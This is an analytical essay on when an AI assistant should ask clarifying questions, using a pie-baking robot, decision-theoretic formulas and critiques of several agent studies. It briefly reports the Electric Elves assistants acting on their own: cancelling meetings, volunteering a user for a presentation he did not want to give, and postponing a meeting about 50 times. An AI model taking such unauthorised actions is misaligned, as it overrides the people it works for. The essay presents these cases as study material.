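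*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) allows hedges, even though it builds its cautious policies only from nondominated ones, which are policies that are optimal for some feasible reward. The feasible rewards are all those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so the average of two feasible rewards is also feasible, and a hedge can be optimal for that average. But the planner then has to search a continuous range of rewards instead of a short list, and finding all the nondominated policies is hard.

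The search may turn up actions that no one had thought of. *Stochastic programming and the option of doing it differently* (Wallace, 2010) compares option theory, which puts a value on being able to choose later, with stochastic programming, which optimizes a plan over many possible futures. Wallace writes that option theory can only value options that someone has already identified, while stochastic programming can help find them. In the pie example, a robot might discover that it could bake a mixed-fruit pie, which Alice would value at 7 whichever filling she prefers.

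The mixed pie also makes questions less valuable. The robot can now get 7 without knowing which filling Alice wants, so finding out adds only 3 instead of 4. If Alice can answer and a question subtracts 1, the robot should still ask. If she can't answer, or if a question would subtract more than 3, it should bake the mixed pie. It can make the dough first in either case.

### Where the saving comes from

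If nothing changes while the robot is working, making the dough before asking has no advantage. The robot earns 10 − 1 = 9 whether it asks before making the dough or between making the dough and adding the filling.

Suppose the dough takes 15 minutes, and filling and baking the pie take another 30. In one case, Alice takes 20 minutes to reply to a message. In the other, nobody can reach her for the first 15 minutes, but then she answers at once.

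| Order of work | Reply takes 20 minutes | Away for 15 minutes, then replies at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get the answer, then make the dough, then fill and bake | 65 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Make the dough, then ask, then fill and bake | 65 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Ask, make the dough while waiting, then fill and bake | 50 minutes | Not possible |

In both cases the best order saves 15 minutes, because the robot makes the dough when it would otherwise be waiting. In general, if the answer cannot arrive for t minutes and every candidate needs the same w minutes of work, doing that work in the meantime saves the smaller of t and w.

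The robot should start on the dough if Alice is away, but if she is slow to reply, it should send the question first, even though it won't need the answer until the dough is ready. Once time affects the reward, making the dough first no longer meets the condition in the slow-reply case, because a robot that finishes the dough before asking can have the right pie ready in 50 minutes only by a lucky guess. A planner like the one in *SPA* would therefore take 65 minutes if it asked immediately before the step that needs the answer.

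In the slow-reply case, the robot also has five minutes to spare after finishing the dough. It could spend them peeling apples, which would be useful half the time. Since the robot would be guessing the filling, this is worth doing only if the time it may save is worth more than the apples it may waste.

Working first can also make the question unnecessary. In Shah's kitchen example on TalkRL, the robot first loads the dishwasher, and by the time it finishes, it may have seen what the person is making. Suppose there is a 40% chance that, while the robot is making dough, Alice takes a fruit out of the freezer that shows which filling she wants, and an independent 10% chance that a grocery delivery is cancelled, leaving only one possible filling. If the robot waits, it has to ask only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time, instead of every time.

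### Actions that are nearly robust

Few actions are completely harmless under every candidate. Alice might turn out not to want a pie at all, in which case the dough wastes some flour. If the flour is worth 0.3, then making the dough is robust to within 0.3. More generally, an action is robust to within ε if, for every plan π that starts with another action, some plan π′ that starts with this one satisfies

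U_θ(π′) ≥ U_θ(π) − ε for every candidate θ.

Averaging over the candidates as before shows that taking the action first lowers the expected reward by at most ε, whatever the robot believes. In the hallway example, going to the kitchen is robust to within 1. Going to the hallway is robust to within 2, because the robot can still ask once it is there and earn 7 instead of 9. Asking a question that takes no time and changes nothing else is always robust to within the penalty for asking it.

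The robot can weigh this small possible loss against the time saved by starting early. Suppose each minute of delay subtracts 0.05 from the value of a pie, and Alice is away for the first 15 minutes. Starting the dough now gains 0.75 if she wants a pie and loses 0.3 if she doesn't. The robot should therefore start unless it thinks the chance that she doesn't want a pie is above 71%. But ten actions in a row that are each robust to within 0.3 could lower the reward by as much as 3.

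A related measure compares a plan with what the robot could have earned if it had known the reward from the start:

Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π)

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the minimax regret rule to choose a policy when the reward is only partly specified. This rule picks the policy whose largest regret, across all feasible rewards, is smallest. The statistician Savage had suggested the rule without endorsing it. In the hallway example, the largest regret is 1 for staying in the kitchen, 3 for asking in the hallway and 10 for guessing, so the rule selects staying in the kitchen.

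The rule needs no probabilities and limits how much the robot can lose, which is useful when no one can say how likely each candidate is. When the robot has good probabilities, the rule can be too cautious. If there is a 95% chance that the green door is right, opening it is worth 9.5 on average, but the rule still keeps the robot in the kitchen. A robot that maximizes expected reward would choose the kitchen only if each door had less than a 90% chance of being right.

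A plan can also have a large regret without being bad. If the robot can't reach Alice and there is no mixed pie, every pie it could bake has a largest regret of 8, because the filling may be wrong. Choosing a different filling wouldn't remove that regret, though an answer from Alice could.

### Losing the chance to ask

Some actions look robust but make it impossible to ask later. Suppose Alice is at home but leaves for the office in 10 minutes, and no one can reach her after that. The dough takes 15 minutes. If the robot makes the dough first, she will be gone by the time it needs a filling, and it will have to bake an apple pie for an expected reward of 6, instead of the 9 it would earn by asking first.

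The simple test doesn't account for this. In each of its separate plans the robot already knows the filling, so Alice's departure makes no difference and making the dough first passes the test. The sound condition rules it out, because asking first earns 9 under every candidate, whereas making the dough and then guessing apple earns 10 under one candidate and 2 under the other two.

The same thing can happen without a deadline. The robot might go down to a cellar with no phone signal to fetch flour, or run down its battery on a job that could have waited. Every pie needs flour, but if the robot can't get back before Alice leaves, it should ask her before it goes.

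If the robot doesn't know how long Alice will stay, it has to weigh the chance that it won't need to ask her against the risk that she leaves before it can. Suppose again that there is a 40% chance that she shows which filling she wants while the robot is making the dough. If she is sure to stay, making the dough first is worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 on average, compared with 9 for asking first. If she leaves early without showing which filling she wants, making the dough first is worth only 6. If the probability of this is s, making the dough first is worth 9.4 − 3.4 × s on average, so the robot should ask first if s is more than about 12%.

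## Deferring a question, and how long it can wait

Suppose Alice has decided on an apple pie for a party this evening, and a grocer will deliver the apples in the afternoon. There is a 10% chance that he has none. If so, the robot will have to make another dessert and will need to know which ones her guests can eat. Which desserts they can eat is a contingent question, meaning that the answer matters only if some event occurs during the task. The robot can ask it now, while Alice is in the kitchen, or wait and ask only if the apples don't come.

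### Questions that may never matter

Asking now lowers the reward by c, whatever happens later. If the robot waits, the apples will probably arrive and it will never need to ask. With probability p they don't arrive, and the robot tries to reach Alice. A question in the afternoon costs m times as much as one now, because by then she will be busy with something else. With probability u the robot can't reach her at all, so it has to guess, and it loses L on average compared with knowing the answer. Waiting is better if

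p × [(1 − u) × m × c + u × L] < c

Suppose p = 0.1, c = 1, m = 3 and u = 0.2. If the average loss from guessing, L, is 20, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.64. That is less than the loss of 1 from asking now, so the robot should wait. If L is 50, the expected loss from waiting is 1.24, so the robot should ask at the start. The two options have the same expected loss when L is 38.

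When L is 50, the risk of not reaching Alice accounts for 1.0 of the 1.24. If the robot could always reach her, the total would be only 0.3, however large L was. Alice's phone number for the afternoon may therefore be more useful than her answer about desserts, and it would also help if the oven broke or a guest cancelled. When u is zero, the inequality reduces to p × m < 1. For an event with a 10% chance, asking in advance then makes sense only if asking later is more than ten times as burdensome.

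An assistant that overlooks the option of waiting will ask too many of these questions. If the robot could only ask now or never, it would compare c with p × L, and with L at 20 it would ask about any event with a probability above 5%. If it can also wait, it should ask in advance only when the probability is above roughly 16%.

The inequality assumes that Alice's answer would be equally good at either time and that a later question is worth asking if the event happens. If L is smaller than m × c, the robot should guess without contacting her. The probabilities can change during the day, so the robot has to repeat the comparison. If the grocer sends a message that apples are scarce and p rises to 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is 1.92 even with L at 20, and the robot should ask at once.

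### When the person has not replied yet

A single probability that Alice is unreachable leaves out the most common case, in which she has received the question but hasn't answered it. The robot then has to decide how long to wait. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how they got this wrong in Electric Elves, a system they ran for their own research group around 2000. Each member had a software assistant called Friday, whose jobs included telling colleagues whether its user would make it to a meeting.

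An early version of Friday learned from examples which decisions to leave to its user. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

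Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. Suppose the assistant asks, waits until time T and then decides for itself. If the person's decision is worth Q_H, the assistant's own is worth Q_A, and waiting until time t loses W(t), the expected utility is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + P(no reply by T) × (Q_A − W(T))

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t. Their version also lets the quality of each decision change over time. They find the best T by differentiating, which gives a simple rule when the qualities are constant. If h is the chance of a reply in the next minute, given that none has come so far, the assistant should keep waiting as long as h × (Q_H − Q_A) is more than it loses from another minute's delay.

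In the original pie example, an answer from Alice raises the expected reward from 6 to 10. If she has a 5% chance of replying in any given minute, waiting one more minute has an expected gain of 0.2. The robot should wait while a minute's delay loses 0.05, and bake the apple pie once dinner is so close that a minute's delay loses more than 0.2. If the gain and loss per minute never changed, a five-minute limit would make no sense, because waiting would be as worthwhile after five minutes as at the start. A limit makes sense when the loss per minute grows, or when a long silence suggests that Alice hasn't seen the message.

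The assistant may also be able to give itself more time. Friday could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, which annoyed people less than a wrong cancellation. It could also plan one long postponement instead of 50 short ones. The robot could put the dough in the fridge to keep it from drying out.

While the robot waits for an answer, anything else it does should leave it able to act on that answer. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the best policy for an assistant that can only wait to learn the true reward trades off expected reward against the ability to do well under whichever reward turns out to be true. Suppose the robot could use the only apples to make a salad worth 1 to Alice. There is a 0.5 chance that she wants apple pie, and without the apples she would get a pie worth 2 instead of 10. Making the salad would gain 1 but lose an average of 4 on the pie,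 so the robot should leave the apples alone.

### Work that depends on the answer

When an answer is certain to matter, such as which filling to use, waiting to ask can help only if the robot has other work to do in the meantime, if it may learn the answer without asking, or if Alice will be easier to interrupt later. If it waits, the robot may carry on past the point where it needs the answer and do work that it later has to throw away.

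Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measure this danger by what they call commitment. It is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information, and it runs from 0 to 1. They propose that the value of an answer at time t has an upper limit:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the commitment at time t. Suppose baking a pie takes ten steps, and only the last five depend on the filling. After five steps the commitment is 0, and an answer can still be worth the full 4. After eight steps it is 3/8, so the limit falls to 2.5.

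Gulati and colleagues support the limit only by saying that committed actions cannot be undone, and the limit can fail when they can be undone. Suppose the robot first takes the apples off the shelf. All its work so far depends on the filling, so the commitment is 1 and, under the limit, an answer should be worth nothing. But if swapping the jars reduces the payoff by 0.5, and the robot has to do it half the time, an answer is still worth 3.75. The limit can also be far too generous. Once the pie has been in the oven for an hour, the commitment is only 0.5, yet Alice's answer can no longer improve that pie. The limit fails in both cases because commitment only counts the steps and ignores how much reversing each one would reduce the payoff.

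The idea still leads to predictions that someone can test. Gulati and colleagues divide missing information into four types:

- Goal information concerns what the person wants the agent to produce, such as a file in a particular format.
- Input information concerns where to find the data.
- A constraint is a rule that the result has to obey, such as giving all figures in thousands.
- Context is background knowledge.

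The researchers expected the goal and context to influence nearly every step, so an answer about either would quickly lose value if delayed. They expected the value of an answer about input to decline more slowly, because input affects only the steps that use the data, and an agent can often find the data by looking around. They expected that a late answer about constraints might even disrupt the work.

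### Supplying the missing fact at different times

To test this, Gulati and colleagues used 84 tasks from which some necessary information had been removed. Of these, 36 came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which language-model agents use real software tools. Another 30 came from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix bugs in real programs. The researchers ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only.

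Each model attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition it had the full instructions, and in another it never received the missing fact. In the other five, the researchers supplied the fact in a user message at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the run, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask for it. The percentages are based on the average number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" there means after the first action or two.

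The table shows pass@3, the proportion of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one task attempted by one model, and the last column gives the number of cases.

| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 18 |
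| MCP-Atlas: input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 28 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 23 |
| MCP-Atlas: context | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 |
| TheAgentCompany: goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 65 |
| TheAgentCompany: input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 50 |
| TheAgentCompany: constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15 |
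| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 31 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 12 |

The effect is clearest for goals on MCP-Atlas. Agents that learned the goal at 10% did almost as well as those with full instructions, while those that learned it at 70% did no better than those that never learned it. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but without further information the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the message asking for CSV came at 10%, they produced the right file from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished the wrong file.

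On MCP-Atlas, the benefit of input information started smaller and declined more slowly. In another task, the user asked for data from "the customer database" without naming the table. The agents listed the tables and examined their columns until they found the right one. An early answer from the user would have spared them the search, but the search gave them part of the information that answer would have contained.

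The later the message came, the more actions the agents had taken that did not appear in runs with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions before the message rose from 0% at 10% of the run to 21.7% at 90%. On MCP-Atlas it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, and on SWE-Bench Pro the average number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Gulati and colleagues did not measure commitment itself. They treat these figures as upper limits on wasted work, since an agent may have learned something useful from an action that full instructions would have made unnecessary.

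### How well the claims hold up

Gulati and colleagues' results contradict the claim in their abstract that clarification after the middle of a run leaves the agent worse off than never asking, whatever type of information is missing. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four types of information still helped when supplied 70% or 90% of the way through the run. A constraint supplied at 90% gave a score of 0.68, compared with 0.56 when the agent never received it. The claim fits a few results, mainly those for input on MCP-Atlas, where the score was 0.25 with the information supplied at 90% and 0.33 without it. That is a difference of about two cases out of 28, and the researchers tested only whether late information helped, not whether it did harm.

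The claim that goal information loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run is also too broad. On MCP-Atlas, supplying the information at 30% raised the score by 0.10, about a quarter of the gain from supplying it at 10%. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying the goal at 90% gave more than half the gain from supplying it at 10%. On TheAgentCompany, agents given the goal at any point in the run did no better than agents without it, and full instructions raised the score only to 0.20.

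The contrast between goal and input information is also weaker than it looks. On MCP-Atlas, the gain from input information fell from 0.13 at 10% to 0.03 at 30%, so it too had lost about three quarters of its benefit by then. On that benchmark, the claim that input information stays useful until about 50% rests on a difference of roughly one case. SWE-Bench Pro supports the claim better, since the gain there was still 0.16 at 50%.

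Many of these numbers could easily have come out differently. Goals on MCP-Atlas have only 18 cases, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a fall from 14 successes to nine. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents without the missing context did better than agents with full instructions, which must be chance or a flaw in the comparison. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took a single action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at once and timing could make no difference. The benchmark's 18 tasks and three models should also make 54 cases, but its rows add up to 88, even though Gulati and colleagues write that they assign each case to only one type of information.

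After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found a statistically significant benefit only for goals and constraints, only in tasks an agent was bound to fail without the information, and only in the first 30% of the run. They conclude that earlier is better but there is no sharp cutoff, a more careful reading than the one in the abstract.

They also argue that the effect of timing depends mostly on the task, because different models succeeded and failed in similar places. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two models rank everything in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and from 0.34 to 0.67 across all three benchmarks. But two models will also agree if the same tasks are hard for both. Agreement was highest on the benchmark where timing made the least difference, so it is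 poor evidence about timing.

### When agents could choose for themselves

In the main experiment, agents received the missing facts without asking, and the facts were always correct and provided without burdening anyone. The experiment therefore measures how valuable the information is at each point, but not whether an agent would notice that it was missing and ask a good question. Gulati and colleagues studied this in 300 further sessions on TheAgentCompany, in which three models could ask a simulated user questions. They told the models that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it.

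| Model | Sessions with a question (of 100) | Questions in total | Average point of the first question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 52 | 89 | 43% of the run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 23 | 50% of the run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | none |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in about half its sessions, which is not obviously too much, since every task lacked something. The researchers nonetheless call it an "over-clarifier". Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Claude may have asked better questions, or it may just have been better at the tasks.

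They also conclude that no model asks within the best window, which they put at about the first 10% of the run for goals. That window comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while the free sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where learning the goal early made no measurable difference. GPT-5.2 asks 43% of the way through on average, which by their own account is early enough for input information. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the main experiment measures them against the length of a run with full instructions and the free sessions against the length of the agent's actual run.

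The study, by researchers at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, is still the most direct measurement of how the value of an answer changes during an agent's work. The experiment needs repeating with models newer than the four it tested and with more tasks of each type.

### Why late information sometimes still works

Late answers helped much more in a similar experiment. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) took 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map, removed a necessary detail from each, and supplied it partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 14% of the tasks without the detail, 47% when it came 20% of the way through the run, and 57% when it came at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Gulati and colleagues also tested, completed 13%, 47% and 42%, respectively. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models did worse with late details, but their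 table gives two of those models identical scores at three of the four positions. This looks like a copying error, so the Opus and Sonnet results are safer to rely on.

One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can often redo a web task with little extra work. In one example, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, but named the starting point only after the agent had begun planning the route. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point, recalculated the route and reported the new times. In a failed run, it acknowledged the message but kept the old starting point and reported times for the wrong journey. Most of the recovery happened within about ten actions of the message, so an agent also needs enough time left to use a late answer.

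An answer can also lose its value because the agent doesn't use it, as in the failed run, where the agent could have fixed its work but didn't. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted language models that were still reasoning about mathematics and programming problems, and corrected a detail of the problem, such as the range of possible scores in a contest. The models had taken no actions that needed undoing, yet their accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

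The models often doubted the correction and carried on with the original problem. Wu and colleagues added a short passage, written as if it were the model's own thought, stating that the correction really came from the user. This removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder problems. With the passage in place, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, solved programming problems equally well wherever the correction came, and its reasoning was at most 10% longer than the original.

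The falling scores in Gulati and colleagues' experiment may therefore have two causes. An agent may have done work that it cannot undo, or it may fail to revise work that it could change. Better training or instructions could remove only the second cause, which would let questions wait longer.

### When a question can wait no longer

The clearest deadline is a step the assistant cannot undo, such as baking the pie. If Alice usually takes 20 minutes to reply, the robot has to send the question at least 20 minutes before that step or delay baking until she answers. For a software agent, deleting a file or sending an email can be such a step.

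An assistant may misjudge such a step if its probabilities are wrong. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with a division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. Scerri and colleagues let users set fixed rules that forbade Friday from taking a particular action or required it to leave a decision to the user. Such a rule leads to some unnecessary questions, but it still works when the assistant is confident and wrong.

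An earlier sign is that the plans for the different candidate rewards no longer share a next step, as when the robot has finished the dough and picks up a fruit. The agent that needed a spreadsheet file reached this point near the beginning of its run, when it chose a format. The one looking for customer data could explore the database for a while first. The robot doesn't always have to stop at the branch, because it may be able to go a short way down one path and turn back with little loss. But each step past the branch may be wasted, so the robot should first weigh the burden of asking against the loss from turning back.

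The person's own plans can set the deadline before either of these points. In the party example with L at 20, waiting is worthwhile until the chance of losing contact with Alice reaches about 41%. If she is about to leave and will be out of reach all afternoon, the expected loss from waiting is p × L = 2, so the robot should ask about the dessert before she goes. It shouldn't ask her every question it can think of, though. If the chance that the apples fail to arrive were only 4%, the expected loss would be 0.8, and the robot should let her leave without asking.

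## Asking everything before the task begins

In up-front elicitation, before Alice leaves for the office, the robot asks her everything it might need to know, then bakes without asking anything more. Her answers can also guide later tasks.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe a version for robots. The robot shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which she prefers. It describes each way by a list of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

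R(ξ) = w₁ × Φ₁(ξ) + w₂ × Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a trajectory, meaning everything that happens in one run of the task, and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are its features. The robot knows the features but not the weights, so each set of weights is a candidate reward. There are infinitely many of these, and the robot works with a random sample. The method has five steps:

1. Form a belief about the weights, using demonstrations by the person if there are any.
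2. Choose the comparison that scores highest on some measure of usefulness.
3. Ask the person, and update the belief by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or no comparison is worth asking.
5. Plan the task using the reward learned, typically the average over the final belief.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the robot should watch demonstrations before it asks anything. A demonstration is equally informative before or after the questions, but the robot can choose more informative questions once it has seen one. The same reasoning counts against asking everything before the task, because the robot can also learn from what Alice does during the task without having to ask.

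### Choosing the next comparison

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so the robot may need many comparisons. Much of the research concerns step 2. The best sequence of questions is in general too hard to compute, so these methods pick one question at a time.

In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a measure called volume removal. In Bayes' rule, the total probability drops below 1 until the robot rescales it. Volume removal favours the question with the largest expected drop, which is

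1 − Σ P(y | q)²

where P(y | q) is the probability that the robot gives to answer y. The drop is largest when every answer is equally likely. That sounds sensible, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that a useless question can reach the maximum. If the robot shows Alice two identical pies, she can only pick at random. The robot is then as unsure as possible about what she will say, yet it learns nothing from her choice.

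Their own method uses information gain, which they write as

I(q) = H(answer) − Σ b(θ) × H(answer | θ)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how unsure Alice herself would be. With identical pies both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. The second term also lowers the score of questions that are hard to answer, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

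They give each question a cost and stop asking when no comparison has an information gain above its cost. They state that this is the best possible rule, but it can stop too soon. In the earlier delivery example, the friend lives at one of four addresses, and Alice would rather have the pie in her fridge than at a wrong address. If she answers truthfully, the most informative comparison is between one address and the fridge, which yields 0.81 bits. If a question costs 0.85 bits, the robot asks nothing. But if it went through the addresses one at a time, it would learn the full 2 bits in 2.25 questions on average, at a total cost of 1.91 bits, which is less than the information gained.

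### From weights to behaviour

Volume removal and information gain both ignore what the robot will do with the answer. In 2020 Nils Wilde and colleagues tried to fix this by looking for two plausible rewards where the best plan for each does badly under the other. The robot shows the person both plans and asks which is better. To do this, the robot must be able to find the best plan for any candidate reward, which is often impractical.

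In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer supply a measure of how well two rewards agree. The robot then picks the question that it expects to produce the highest average agreement between two rewards drawn at random from its updated belief. Rewards with different weights that lead to the same behaviour already agree, so the robot gains nothing by telling them apart.

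For the pie, one such measure is the reward Alice would get if the robot baked the best pie for one candidate but the other candidate were true. The table compares the gain in this agreement against the other measures, assuming Alice answers truthfully.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Gain in agreement | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which filling? | 0.62 | 1.49 | 4.96 | 4 |
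| Apple or not? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.04 | 2.4 |
| Cherry or not? | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1.96 | 1.6 |
| Red or blue napkins? | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of two identical pies? | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information gain removes the identical pies, and agreement also removes the napkins. But agreement still differs from value, because it assumes that the robot bakes for a candidate picked at random. That is worth 5.04 before any question, while the best single choice is worth 6. Agreement also leaves out the value of hedges such as the mixed-fruit pie, which is no candidate's best plan.

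Ellis and colleagues tested three other measures of agreement. One compares the answers that two rewards predict, another compares how they rank trajectories, and the third is a distance called EPIC, which ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. In each experiment the robot asked its questions in one setting and used the reward in another:

- In a synthetic test with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
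- In a simulated feeding task, the robot learned where to hold a spoon by asking about one model of robot arm, then used the reward on another.
- In a test of writing quality, it learned from comments on a forum about pets' health and applied the reward to a philosophy forum.

The new method learned rewards that matched the true ones better than information gain did in all three settings, by up to 85% according to the researchers. The settings favor the new method, because information gain doesn't account for where the robot will use the reward. The people were simulated, and the researchers scored the results with the same measures that their method maximizes, so the experiments are weaker evidence of how well a robot would do the task. Choosing a measure is also not simple, since on the writing task the version meant to predict answers matched rankings better than the version meant to match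 rankings.

Dong and colleagues (2026) and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues (2026) go further and value a question directly by the action that follows it. Their agents can also ask once a conversation has begun. A robot that must ask beforehand can account for how common a situation is, but not for whether it will come up on a given day.

### What a separate phase rules out

On the TalkRL podcast, Shah describes asking everything up front as a system with two modules. The first works out what the person wants and passes its belief to the second, which acts on it and cannot ask questions. In an assistance game, a single module does both jobs.

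Neither module could plan to make the dough first and ask about the filling when Alice comes home, because one can only ask and the other can only bake. If the asking phase takes place while she is at the office, the robot has to guess the filling, and its expected reward is 6 instead of 9.

In Shah's second example, a household robot asks its owner what time she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three answers are part of her reward function, so a module that only learns that function has no basis for leaving any of them out. To work out that the last question can wait, the robot has to predict that aliens are very unlikely to come, which makes p close to zero in the deferral inequality, and the other module handles prediction.

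A separate phase also prevents the robot from learning from the person during a task and helping with that same task. A robot with two modules can watch Alice bake a whole cake and then help with the next one. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained two agents to collect objects on a grid, where the assistant had to learn during the task which kind to collect. The agents shared a reward of +1 for each object of the right kind and −1 for any other. When moving carried a penalty, the assistant earned more of the shared reward than its partner. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that advises a person while learning her preferences and biases, so it can reduce only the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

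People sometimes suggested to Shah that the robot could alternate between ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting, but he says this compromise doesn't work. While the robot is acting, it still plans as if it will never hear another answer. If it finishes the dough before Alice comes home, it will add apples instead of waiting. And while it is asking, it still can't tell which answers it will need, because it has no plan.

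Early answers can also be wrong because people are still finding out what they like. Alice may not know whether she likes cherry pie until she has tried one. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps a person who is learning her own preferences from the rewards she receives. They point out that preference learning can fail here if it assumes that people already choose nearly optimally.

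Early thinking about AI alignment also separated learning from acting. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a rough strategy of inferring human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximize them. People saw many problems with this idea, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced their assistance game partly in response.

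### The case for asking first

Shah and his co-authors found that up-front elicitation is equivalent to an assistance game in which all the communication comes first. An ideal assistant could therefore ask everything beforehand whenever that was best, and it would never do worse than a robot that always had to. But real assistants have to approximate optimal behavior, and Shah says that the paper is about agents that act optimally and leaves open how to build them.

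Planning is much easier once the robot has finished asking questions, because it can average the candidate rewards and solve an ordinary Markov decision process. If it can still ask, it has to plan for each possible answer at each possible time. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues note in *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* that larger assistance games need an accurate model of how people behave and solutions to intractable decision problems. A robot may therefore get more reward by asking everything first and planning well than by keeping the option to ask later and planning poorly.

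Asking first also suits people who cannot be reached during the task, such as Alice when she is travelling.

A third advantage is that someone can inspect the learned reward before the robot acts. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, an engineer can read the weights and test them on unusual cases. She might find that the robot would burn a pie to save two minutes. If an assistant learns as it works, she can examine its current beliefs at any time, but she cannot check in advance what it will come to believe. Inspecting the reward beforehand is less useful when it is a large neural network that nobody can read.

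Shah has written that assistance games are a good way to think about how large neural networks should behave once people are using them. He finds it less clear what the framework implies for training, where people are rarely in the loop. On TalkRL he adds that developers can use human feedback to train either a system that learns a reward and then maximizes it or one that behaves like an assistant. So a developer could collect all its comparisons before release and still produce an assistant that asks questions during a task.

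### Reusing the answers

The strongest practical argument for asking first is that one set of answers can serve many tasks. Suppose the robot bakes for Alice 100 times, and 20 questions cover everything that matters. If it asks them all at the start, it averages 0.2 questions per task. A robot that asks 1.5 questions per task, as in the earlier example with "apple or not?", asks 150 in total. From the 14th task onwards, the robot that asked first has asked fewer questions.

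If each question subtracts 1 and the right pie is worth 10, asking first earns 9.8 per task and asking each time earns 8.5. A wrong pie earns 8 less than the right one, so asking first is still better if the early answers lead to the wrong pie less than about 16% of the time.

Now suppose that Alice's preferences change after ten tasks, and that a pie based on her old answers is worth 5 on average. The table shows the total reward over 100 tasks.

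| Alice's preferences | Ask 20 questions once | Ask all 20 again after each change | Ask 1.5 questions in every task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never change | 980 | 980 | 850 |
| Change once, after ten tasks | 530 | 960 | 850 |
| Change after every ten tasks | 530 | 800 | 850 |

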